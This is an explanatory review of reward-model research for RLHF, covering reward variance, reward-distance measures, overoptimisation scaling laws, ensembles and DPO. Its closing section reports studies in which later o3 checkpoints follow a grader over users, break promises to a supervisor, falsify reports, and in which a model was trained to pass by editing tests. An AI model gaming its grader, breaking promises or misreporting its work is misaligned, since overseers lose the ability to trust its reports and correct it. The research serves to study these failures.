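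Tulu and Meta's instruction-following model both come from the same basic Llama model, so even a difference in later training was enough to cause problems. Malik and colleagues did not establish why, but they found that reward models slightly favour responses from the language model they were built on, which may be part of the reason. All 17 runs used the same policy, and only three tested a reward model of different origin, so the size of the effect elsewhere is unknown. The team advises copying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model and applying it to one's own language model, instead of downloading the finished reward model.

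### Why an accurate reward can teach slowly

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical reason why accuracy alone can't predict the result of reinforcement learning. If all the responses a policy is likely to write get nearly the same score, their advantages are close to zero and the policy has almost nothing to learn from, even if the reward model ranks them perfectly.

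The relevant quantity is the *reward variance*, the average squared distance between a response's score and the policy's average score $\bar r$ for that prompt:

$$\operatorname{Var}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\Big[\big(r_\theta(x,y) - \bar r\,\big)^2\Big].$$

The variance of a reward model's scores depends on the policy as well as on the reward model, because responses that the policy almost never writes have little effect on it. Doubling all the scores quadruples the variance, so comparing reward models by variance makes sense only when their scores are on a common scale.

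Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. The policy writes A and B about half the time each, and C once in a million attempts.

| Response | True reward | Accurate model | Less accurate model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.51 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0.50 | −1 |
| C | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The accurate model ranks all three pairs correctly. The less accurate one ranks B and C in the wrong order, so its accuracy is 67 percent. But the reward variance is about 0.00003 under the accurate model and 1 under the other. The push towards A is A's probability times its advantage, or $0.5 \times 0.005 = 0.0025$ under the accurate model and $0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$ under the less accurate one. Without a KL penalty, the policy therefore takes about 200 times as long to learn to write A with the accurate model. The less accurate model's mistake about C does no harm here, because the policy almost never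 writes C.

The main theorem generalises this. Let $t_\delta$ be the training time until the policy's average reward for a prompt has risen by $\delta$. Then

$$t_\delta \;\geq\; c \cdot \big(\text{average reward variance at the start}\big)^{-1/3},$$

where the average is over the training prompts. The factor $c$ depends on $\delta$, the strength of the KL penalty, the maximum length of a response and how sensitive the policy's outputs are to its parameters. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times as long. The bound applies to the true reward as well as to the learned one. Earlier work had shown that the gradient is small when the variance is low. The new proof shows that the gradient also can't grow quickly during training, so the policy stays stuck for a while.

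Two further theorems use a simplified policy with a separate parameter for each response. For any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that takes arbitrarily long to raise the true reward, and an almost completely inaccurate one that raises it quickly. There are also pairs of reward models where one works better for training some policies and the other works better for training others. The theorems prove that such cases exist but don't show that they are common. Best-of-N sampling doesn't have this problem, because it uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice. These results fit the pattern in the RewardBench 2 experiments, although nobody measured the reward variance in those runs.

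Razin and colleagues tested the theory on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. They used an existing reward model as the *gold reward*, a stand-in for the true reward, so they could measure errors. They then trained five reward models on comparisons labelled with the gold reward. The share of comparisons between the policy's own responses varied across the five, and the rest used other models' responses from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. A sixth reward model ranked responses exactly as the gold reward did but gave them scores that were closer together.

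| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on UltraFeedback | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Squeezed gold reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the squeezed reward raised the gold reward much more slowly than training on the less accurate models did. In the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on one learned reward worked better than training on the gold reward directly. After one pass, the increase in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback. These figures come from only six reward models, and the deliberately squeezed one contributes to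 the negative correlations with accuracy. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the increase best, with a correlation of 0.94.

High variance alone does not make a reward model good enough. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the one with the lowest score on the original RewardBench had the highest variance for every policy. Training with it produced the largest rise in its own score but, because of its errors, not the largest rise in gold reward. The best reward model also differed between policies. Before training, a developer can use little compute to sample responses from the policy and measure both the reward model's accuracy and its variance on them.

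### Measuring the distance between two rewards

In control tasks, researchers have tried to evaluate learned rewards without training a policy. Training takes a lot of computation, and a policy may fail because of the reinforcement learning algorithm rather than the reward. A policy may also succeed even though the reward is wrong. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a user who prefers state A to B and B to C, and a learned reward that ranks A first but C above B. The agent goes to A, as the user wants. If A later becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the user's last choice.

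EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) measures the distance between two reward functions directly. Potential shaping and changes of scale alter reward values without altering the best policies, so EPIC removes both in two steps rather than simply subtracting one function from the other.

1. **Remove the shaping.** The program replaces each reward function $R$ with a standard form:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big].$$

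Here $S$ and $S'$ are random states and $A$ is a random action, all drawn independently from fixed distributions. Shaping $R$ with a potential $\Phi$ whose average over states is $m$ adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the first term. It adds $\gamma^2 m - \gamma\Phi(s')$, $\Phi(s) - \gamma m$ and $\gamma m - \gamma^2 m$ to the three terms in the brackets, respectively. These additions cancel, so the shaped and unshaped rewards have the same standard form.

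2. **Compare without regard to scale.** The program samples many transitions, computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two standard forms, and converts it into a distance:

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites.

Gleave and colleagues prove an upper bound on the *regret*, the true return lost by optimising the learned reward instead of the true one. The bound is proportional to the distance between the two rewards and holds even if the transition rules change. It also grows with a factor $K$, which is large when the sampled transitions rarely include those that the best policies make. In a task with ten states and four actions, $K$ can reach 400 under uniform sampling. With a discount factor of 0.99, the bound for a distance of 0.01 is then weaker than the trivial one set by the size of the rewards.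 The theorem is therefore more useful as a reason to trust the distance measure than as a way to certify a particular network.

The measure also predicted results in practice. The team learned rewards for a small maze using several methods, then trained new policies on each reward before and after moving the wall. They also designed a reward, Mirage, that matches the true reward everywhere except near one distant spot, which gives more reward than the goal. Returns closer to zero are better.

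| Reward | EPIC distance from the true reward | Return in the original maze | Return with the wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from exact reward values | 0.03 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.06 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, state only | 0.40 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | 0.89 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.40 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

These distances were measured on a mixture of random and expert behaviour. With random behaviour alone, the distance for Mirage was 0.02, lower than for either of the good learned rewards, because random movement rarely reached the distant spot. With expert behaviour alone, it was below 0.0001. Like accuracy, a distance can be no more reliable than the transitions used to measure it.

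Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, found a deeper problem with EPIC, which is that it ignores redistribution between outcomes. Recall the slippery floor, where −5 for a successful step and 45 for a slip average to zero. If two rewards share a very large component of this kind, they correlate almost perfectly, even if what remains favours opposite actions. Their family of distances, STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), removes redistribution as well as shaping. One version replaces each reward with

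$$c(R)(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[R(s,a,S') + \gamma V^\pi(S')\big] - V^\pi(s),$$

where $S'$ is drawn from the environment's real transitions and $\pi$ can be any fixed policy, such as acting at random. This is the advantage of each action under $\pi$. The program then divides the result by its size and measures the ordinary distance between the two.

A STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies the same way. It also bounds regret from both sides. Let $J_1$ and $J_2$ be a policy's average return under the two rewards. If the second reward rates $\pi_2$ at least as highly as $\pi_1$, then

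$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \;\leq\; U \cdot \big(\max_\pi J_1(\pi) - \min_\pi J_1(\pi)\big) \cdot d(R_1,R_2)$$

for some constant $U$. The matching lower bound means that a large distance always reflects some pair of policies between which the second reward would choose badly. Skalse and colleagues prove that any other distance with both properties agrees with STARC up to constant factors.

In 49,152 comparisons of random rewards in small random environments, the correlation with regret was 0.78 for EPIC and 0.86 for this version of STARC. For DARD, a 2022 method that also uses the environment's transitions, it was 0.78. Estimates for larger tasks are noisier. On a simulated robot arm, STARC ranked four altered rewards correctly, but it estimated a distance of about 0.9 between two equivalent rewards whose true distance is 0. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) develops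 another successor to EPIC for cases where few of the possible transitions have been sampled.

All these methods need a reward to compare with, and outside benchmarks the true reward is unknown. Gleave and colleagues suggest building a reference from a large human dataset and using it to judge rewards learned from less data. If the reference is within 0.05 of the true reward, a network at distance 0.10 from the reference is at most 0.15 from the true reward. But the 0.05 also has to be established somehow. They also suggest looking for clusters of similar rewards learned by different methods, since agreement makes an accidental error less likely, though it would not reveal a bias that all the datasets share.

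### Training a fresh policy

The AIRL rewards in the maze did well when judged by the policies trained alongside them, which scored −5.4 and −5.1, about as well as policies trained on the true reward. Only policies trained from scratch on the finished rewards failed. This is surprising for the state-only version, because Fu and colleagues had found that such a reward transferred well in the same kind of maze.

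McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, turned this into a general test. They freeze the learned reward, train a new, randomly initialized policy on it, and measure that policy's true return. Ibarz and colleagues had already done something similar with Atari games, but most papers report results only for the policy trained alongside the reward.

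That policy can perform well even when the learned reward has serious faults. On the simulated runner Half-Cheetah, McKinney and colleagues varied how long the original policy trained between rounds of comparisons, while keeping the number of comparisons the same. With more training, the original policy got better but the fresh policies got worse. When the original policy trained for 8 million steps in total, nearly all the comparisons were between clips of good running, whereas with 1 million steps they also covered bad and mediocre running. The fresh policies probably did worse because the comparisons from longer training contain little information about how to get from stumbling to running, which an experienced policy doesn't need.

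A simpler task showed another cause. The agent earns reward for staying in one of two connected rooms, so the original policy rarely visits the other room and the comparisons contain little information about it. A single reward network sometimes gave a high score to a spot in that other room by chance. The fresh policies learned to go to such spots, and many earned almost no true reward. Averaging five networks removed the problem because they seldom made the same error in the same place, but it hardly changed the original policy's performance. Both tasks were simple, and a program supplied the comparisons. McKinney and colleagues warn that the remedies may not work at a larger scale.

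Failing the test doesn't matter to someone who needs only one policy for one environment, because they can keep the policy and discard the reward. But developers who publish a reward model, or plan to use it on a later language model, depend on the property the test measures.

A reward that passes this test can still fail when a policy trains on it for longer. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) used human-style preferences to repair faulty rewards for controlling traffic, managing blood glucose and responding to a pandemic. New policies trained on the repaired rewards were close to optimal in all three tasks, but the glucose policy got worse when it trained for many more steps than the repair had used. The paper advises training a new policy for the same number of steps as the repair, so a reward that passes the test is good enough only for about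 that much optimisation.

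## What happens when a policy is optimised against a learned reward?

A policy trained on a learned reward usually improves at first. If it trains on the same reward for long enough, its scores keep rising while the true quality of its behaviour levels off and then falls, which researchers call *overoptimisation*. The policy learns the wrong behaviour because optimisation favours whatever the reward model overrates. This is a different problem from too little reward variance, which slows learning.

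### Why selection finds overestimates

Suppose the reward model's score for a response is the true score plus a random error. Across responses, the true score and the error are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the reward model doesn't overrate or underrate responses on average. If a program samples 16 responses and keeps the one the reward model scores highest, that response's reward model score averages 2.50, but its true score averages only 1.25. A response can score highest because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and usually both contribute.

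Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule. If the true scores $X$ and the errors $Z$ are normal and independent with mean 0, a response with score $s$ has an expected true score of

$$s \cdot \frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X) + \operatorname{Var}(Z)}.$$

If the errors and the true scores have equal variance, on average half of the score $s$ reflects the true score. If the errors have three times the variance, only a quarter does. The expected true score still rises with $s$ in both cases, so this kind of error makes the gains smaller than they look but never makes further selection harmful.

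The true score falls only if the errors are worse among the responses that the reward model scores highest. Suppose one response in 1,000 has a flaw that raises the reward model's score to 10, when its true score is −2.

| Responses sampled | Score, random error only | True score, random error only | Score, with the flaw | True score, with the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
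| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 2.62 | 1.20 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 4.16 | 1.41 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 8.01 | −0.42 |

The flaw turns up in fewer than 2 percent of batches of 16 responses, so it hardly matters at that size, but it turns up in 63 percent of batches of 1,000, and the flawed response then gets the highest score. Reinforcement learning can have the same effect with fewer samples, because a policy that gets a high score for one flawed response becomes more likely to write another.

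### The rise and fall of the gold reward

Measuring this curve precisely with human judgements would cost too much, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model in place of people. This "gold" model, the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher. The team trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and tracked the policy's gold score.

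They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-N, a formula gives this divergence. Let $u$ be the share of possible responses that a given response outscores. For an ordinary sample, $u$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of $N$ samples, its density is $Nu^{N-1}$, since any of the $N$ samples can win and the other $N-1$ must score lower. If no two responses tie, the divergence is therefore

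$$\int_0^1 N u^{N-1} \log\big(N u^{N-1}\big)\, du = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

The divergence is 1.84 for $N = 16$ and 5.91 for $N = 1{,}000$. It grows only with the logarithm of $N$, so moving much further from the starting policy takes very many samples.

With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, two curves fitted the gain in gold reward:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

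Each method has its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the proxy's errors eat into the gain. Setting the derivatives to zero gives the peaks. For best-of-N, $\alpha - 2\beta d = 0$, so the peak is at

$$d = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \quad\text{with a gain of } \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}.$$

For reinforcement learning, $\alpha - \beta\log d - \beta = 0$, so the peak is at

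$$d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \quad\text{with a gain of } \beta e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}.$$

Two examples with invented numbers show where the gain peaks. A best-of-N curve with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$ peaks at $d = 2.5$ with a gain of 1.25. This corresponds to a KL divergence of 6.25, or about 1,400 samples per prompt. The gain falls back to zero at $d = 5$. A reinforcement learning curve with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$ peaks at $d = 4.48$, a KL divergence of about 20, with a gain of 1.79. The reinforcement learning formula is inaccurate very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

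Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples. They then ran the experiment with up to 60,000, and the formula predicted the new results well, which makes it more convincing than a formula fitted after all the results were known.

Larger proxies were harder to exploit, with $\beta$ falling smoothly as the number of parameters grew. Proxies of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Training once on 8,000 different comparisons helped, but training four times on the same 2,000 did not. A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a better position and so gained less than the smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

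Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N to achieve the same gain, so a divergence that is safe for one method does not indicate what is safe for the other. The two methods looked much more alike in a plot of gold score against proxy score.

These curves are averages over many prompts, and results for single prompts are erratic. One prompt was the riddle of what is full of holes but still holds water. From 10 responses, a proxy with 12 million parameters picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. From 100 responses, it picked a description of a tornado, which the proxy scored much higher and the gold model much lower, at −0.34. From 30,000, it picked a description of a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55.

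The design measures only the errors that arise between the labels and the proxy. It treats the gold model as always right, but real labels can reward the wrong thing, as user ratings did before the GPT-4o update. Optimising against human labels could therefore do more harm than these curves show.

### How much optimisation can the data support?

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of more comparisons, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias propose one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (2026). With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, the best achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of $\log M$ or of $K$, whichever is smaller.

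Their mathematical model has a large pool of possible responses, whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Each response suits a given prompt with probability $p$. A base policy picks a suitable response without knowing anything about the rewards. An informed policy can use the comparisons, but its divergence from the base policy must average at most $K$. Its average gain $\Delta$ over the base policy then satisfies

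$$\Delta \leq \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

The proof bounds the gain once by the KL budget and once by the data. For the KL budget, let $R$ be the reward of the chosen response. The base policy chooses blindly, so for any $t > 0$ its average of $e^{t(R-\mu)}$ is at most $e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$, as for a normal variable. A standard inequality limits how much a change of distribution can raise an average. The new average of any quantity $f$ is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the old average of $e^f$. With $f = t(R - \mu)$, this gives

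$$t\Delta \leq K + \frac{t^2\sigma^2}{2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta \leq \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}.$$

The right side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

The bound from the data ignores the KL budget. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and on average at most $2pM$ of those suit the prompt. The comparisons contain no information about any other response, so choosing one of the others gains nothing on average. Let $Z$ be the largest value of $R_i - \mu$ among the suitable responses in the data, or 0 if none is above average. The gain is at most the average of $Z$. Because the exponential of a maximum is no larger than the sum of the exponentials,

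$$e^{t\Delta} \leq \mathbb{E}\big[e^{tZ}\big] \leq 1 + 2pM\,e^{t^2\sigma^2/2} \leq (1 + 2pM)\,e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}.$$

Taking logarithms and dividing by $t$ gives the same expression as before, with $\log(1 + 2pM)$ in place of $K$. Choosing the best $t$ as before completes the proof.

No method can beat this bound, but for large budgets, a simple one achieves a gain within a factor of about $\sqrt{2}$ of it. This method ranks about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses by comparing every pair, then picks the highest-ranked one that suits the prompt.

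The limit rises slowly with data. Squaring the number of comparisons, say from 1,000 to a million, doubles $\log M$ and raises the data-limited gain by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 41 percent. A KL budget much above $\log(pM)$ brings no further gain. The theorem predicts that a policy that maximised the best possible estimate of the reward would stop improving but would not get worse. Real reward models are worse than the best possible estimate, so further optimisation can do harm.

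Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. A 4-billion-parameter language model generated 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and the gold model compared them in pairs. The team trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. They then varied $N$ on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each, and recorded the highest average gold reward each proxy reached.

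For the smallest proxy, a curve based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2 percent of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3 percent for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1 percent for $M$. For the larger proxies, the $\sqrt{\log M}$ curve explained 97 to 99 percent. It still explained about 95 to 96 percent when the team added noise that changed about a third of the labels.

The evidence against faster growth is strong, but a curve based on $\log M$ without the square root explained 99.0 percent for the smallest proxy and did slightly better than $\sqrt{\log M}$ when the labels were noisy. Each fit used only ten trained proxies and allowed for an added constant, so it tests the shape of the curve but not the 41 percent figure. The experiments covered best-of-N and a reweighting of sampled responses that imitates the ideal KL-penalised policy. They did not train a policy or use human labels, so they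 do not show whether the rule holds for ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback.

### KL penalties and heavy-tailed errors

The usual defence is a KL penalty, but in Gao and colleagues' experiments it only had the effect of stopping training early. The penalty made training settle at a smaller divergence. At any given divergence, it raised the proxy score but left the gold reward unchanged, which widened the gap between apparent and real quality. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

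Stopping early is useful if large errors are rare enough, but *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that it can fail completely when the errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extreme values become rarer more slowly than under any exponential curve. Suppose the reference policy writes a certain response once in a million attempts, and the reward model overrates it by 10,000 points. A new policy that writes it once in a thousand attempts gains about 10 points of average reward at a KL divergence of 0.006. If the errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, raising the average error by 10 points would take a divergence of at least 50.

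Kwa and colleagues prove that when the learned reward's errors are heavy-tailed, some policies achieve arbitrarily high learned reward with almost no KL divergence from the reference policy, yet are no better than it. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, relaxing the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit.

They then examined two open reward models, the larger with 7 billion parameters. On 16,000 texts written by a chat model, the larger model's scores looked roughly normally distributed. A search for token sequences with extreme scores also found little to exploit. Using the best sequence in 1 percent of responses would have produced a divergence of 13.35 but raised the average reward by less than 0.03 points.

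This is reassuring about those two models, but light-tailed scores only suggest light-tailed errors, and the errors of real reward models are probably not independent of quality. However, the theorem proves only that harmful policies exist near the reference policy, not that training finds them. Capping the reward would also rule out this particular failure.

### Ensembles

Another defence is to combine several reward models into an *ensemble*, as McKinney and colleagues did in the task with two rooms. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and combined their scores in three ways: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty proportional to the variance among the five scores. They followed Gao and colleagues' design, with a gold model of 7 billion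 parameters, but in some experiments they reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between people.

In best-of-N sampling, taking the models' lowest score or applying the variance penalty prevented overoptimisation for up to 12,500 samples. The final gold reward was up to about 30 percent higher than with a single reward model when the labels were clean, and about 75 percent higher when they were noisy. With noisy labels, taking the plain average still led to overoptimisation, because one model's large overestimate can raise the average.

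Overoptimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. The cautious combinations reduced it, but Coste and colleagues had to add a small KL penalty to eliminate it. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as strong, which noticeably reduced performance.

Ensembles cannot correct a mistake that all the members share. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much this matters. If $J$ reward models have errors with variance $\sigma^2$ and an average correlation of $\rho$, the error of their mean has variance

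$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right).$$

With five models and a correlation of 0.5, this is $0.6\sigma^2$, about the same as with 1.7 independent models. Adding more models cannot bring it below $0.5\sigma^2$.

Disagreement between the models does not reveal the shared error either. If the labellers liked confident answers, all five models would overrate a confident mistake, and their scores would agree. Afrin and Shihab prove that the scores alone can never identify a shared error, because adding any amount to a response's true quality and subtracting the same amount from every model's error leaves all the scores unchanged. Finding shared errors requires outside evidence, such as a program that checks answers. If the outside measure is noisy, its noise cannbe distinguished from an error that all the models share. Two measures with independent errors can solve this problem.

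### Pessimistic scores

A single reward model can also be made more cautious by lowering its scores for unusual responses. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, train a small network, $P$, to predict the reward model's hidden state, $T$, on typical responses. The prediction tends to be poor on responses unlike those, so its error serves as a measure of uncertainty:

$$r_{\text{cautious}}(x,y) = r_\theta(x,y) - \lambda\,\lVert P(x,y) - T(x,y)\rVert^2.$$

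Best-of-N then picks the response with the highest cautious score. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best $N$ and at $N = 512$ for responses from a 3-billion-parameter language model. The small network was trained only on responses to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, then 71.5 | 82.6, then 81.1 | 81.3, then 80.3 |
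| MATH-500, harder mathematics | 11.5, then 8.5 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 13.6, then 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard, varied reasoning tasks | 17.3, then 1.7 | 18.5, then 11.0 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

On familiar problems, the penalty removed most of the decline. On BigBench-Hard, accuracy still fell from 18.5 to 11.0 percent, and on both unfamiliar tests, ignoring the reward model and picking the most typical response worked better. The penalty was therefore partly compensating for the reward model's inaccuracy on these tasks. It would also penalise correct answers that were unusual.

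*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that keeping a policy close to a reference policy while it learns from a fixed dataset can make it exploit the learned reward more once reinforcement learning begins.

### Fresh comparisons

Collecting fresh comparisons as the policy changes addresses the cause of the overestimates more directly. Gao and colleagues used their curve to predict the benefit. Suppose a policy covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. Every round contributes a gain of $\frac{d}{k}\big(\alpha - \beta\log\frac{d}{k}\big)$, so the total is

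$$d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k).$$

The extra gain is $\beta d\log k$. In the invented example, four rounds would raise the gain at the peak distance from 1.79 to 4.28. The formula assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, and it must fail when the rounds become very short.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. The reward models became more robust from round to round, and the gold scores rose. But most variants gained little after the third round, and every variant still showed some overoptimisation after the fourth.

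Wolf and colleagues found that training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far worked much better than the alternatives. Restarting the policy from its original version in every round was the safest choice, although it limited how far the policy could improve. Policies that carried on from the previous round often failed to recover from early overoptimisation. The study used simulated labels and small models, so the number of useful rounds may differ in other settings.

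### Direct preference optimisation overoptimises too

DPO has no separate reward network, but it shows the same pattern. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise online posts. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which replace DPO's logistic loss with other functions, with seven strengths of KL constraint. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

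As the constraint weakened, the win rate rose and then fell. With a weak constraint, models often did best after a quarter of the data and then got worse. Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well. The smallest model overoptimised almost at once, while the largest showed little or no decline with IPO. Correcting for summary length did not solve the problem.

This happens because the loss depends only on responses in the dataset, while the policy assigns a probability to every possible response. Suppose a prompt has three responses that are equally likely under the reference policy. The dataset contains one vote for A over B, one for B over A, and nothing about C. A policy that gives A and B 50 percent each has the lowest possible loss, but so does one that gives them 1 percent each and C 98 percent, even if C is nonsense. In a small simulated task, all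 three methods moved probability to responses outside the data.

Rafailov and colleagues also found that the accuracy of the implicit reward barely predicted the win rate among models of the same size, so developers cannot rely on it to decide when to stop training. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) applies the worst-case rule used with reward model ensembles. Its method trains several policies on different parts of the data and optimises the lowest of their implicit rewards.

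### Do policies come to pursue the grader itself?

A policy can exploit a reward model's errors without representing the reward model, because training makes high-scoring responses more common. It could also learn the more general strategy of working out what its grader scores highly and doing that. The grader is whatever scores the policy's outputs, such as a learned reward model. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this strategy *reward-seeking* in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*.

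Ordinary tests cannot detect reward-seeking, because a policy that seeks reward and one that does what the developers intend behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. The researchers therefore changed what a model believed about its grader. They fine-tuned two copies of the model, each on a different set of invented memos, news articles and other documents, with thousands of documents in all. In one set, the grader preferred one style of Python code and users preferred another. In the other set, these preferences were reversed. If both copies write code in the style their grader supposedly prefers, the model is favouring the grader over users.

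The documents had to give the grader and someone else conflicting preferences, because in early trials with only one stated preference, models seemed to generalise it to everyone else. The documents described only preferences, never how AI models behaved, so that the models had no behaviour to copy. As a check, the team trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified the right target, but on three of four tests it wrongly suggested that the version trained to please users favoured the grader.

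The main experiment used four checkpoints from the reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, taken before any safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later checkpoints were more likely to follow the grader when it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. Their behaviour changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader, so they had not simply become more responsive to the documents.

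The team then tested honesty by making the model promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish its coding task. One set of documents claimed that the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other set claimed the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
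|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint was more honest than the early one when it believed honesty would earn reward, and far less honest when it believed the opposite. The pattern was similar in a second test, in which the model could falsify a report.

Training that rewards cheating seems to make models shift further towards a grader's preferences. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained a version of gpt-oss-120b on coding tasks that it could pass by editing the tests. On a test of coding style, this version shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. The same kind of training raised the shift from 2 points to 15 in Kimi K2.5, another open model.

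The trend over training comes from a single run of one model, mostly on short coding tasks. Models sometimes failed to recall the documents, and fine-tuning on those documents may have changed more than the intended belief. The grader described in the documents was an automatic code grader, not a network fitted to human preferences, so the evidence about policies trained on learned rewards is indirect.

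If such policies do learn to seek reward, a more accurate reward model may not prevent it. Højmark and colleagues point out that training cannot penalise a policy that correctly predicts its grader's judgements.
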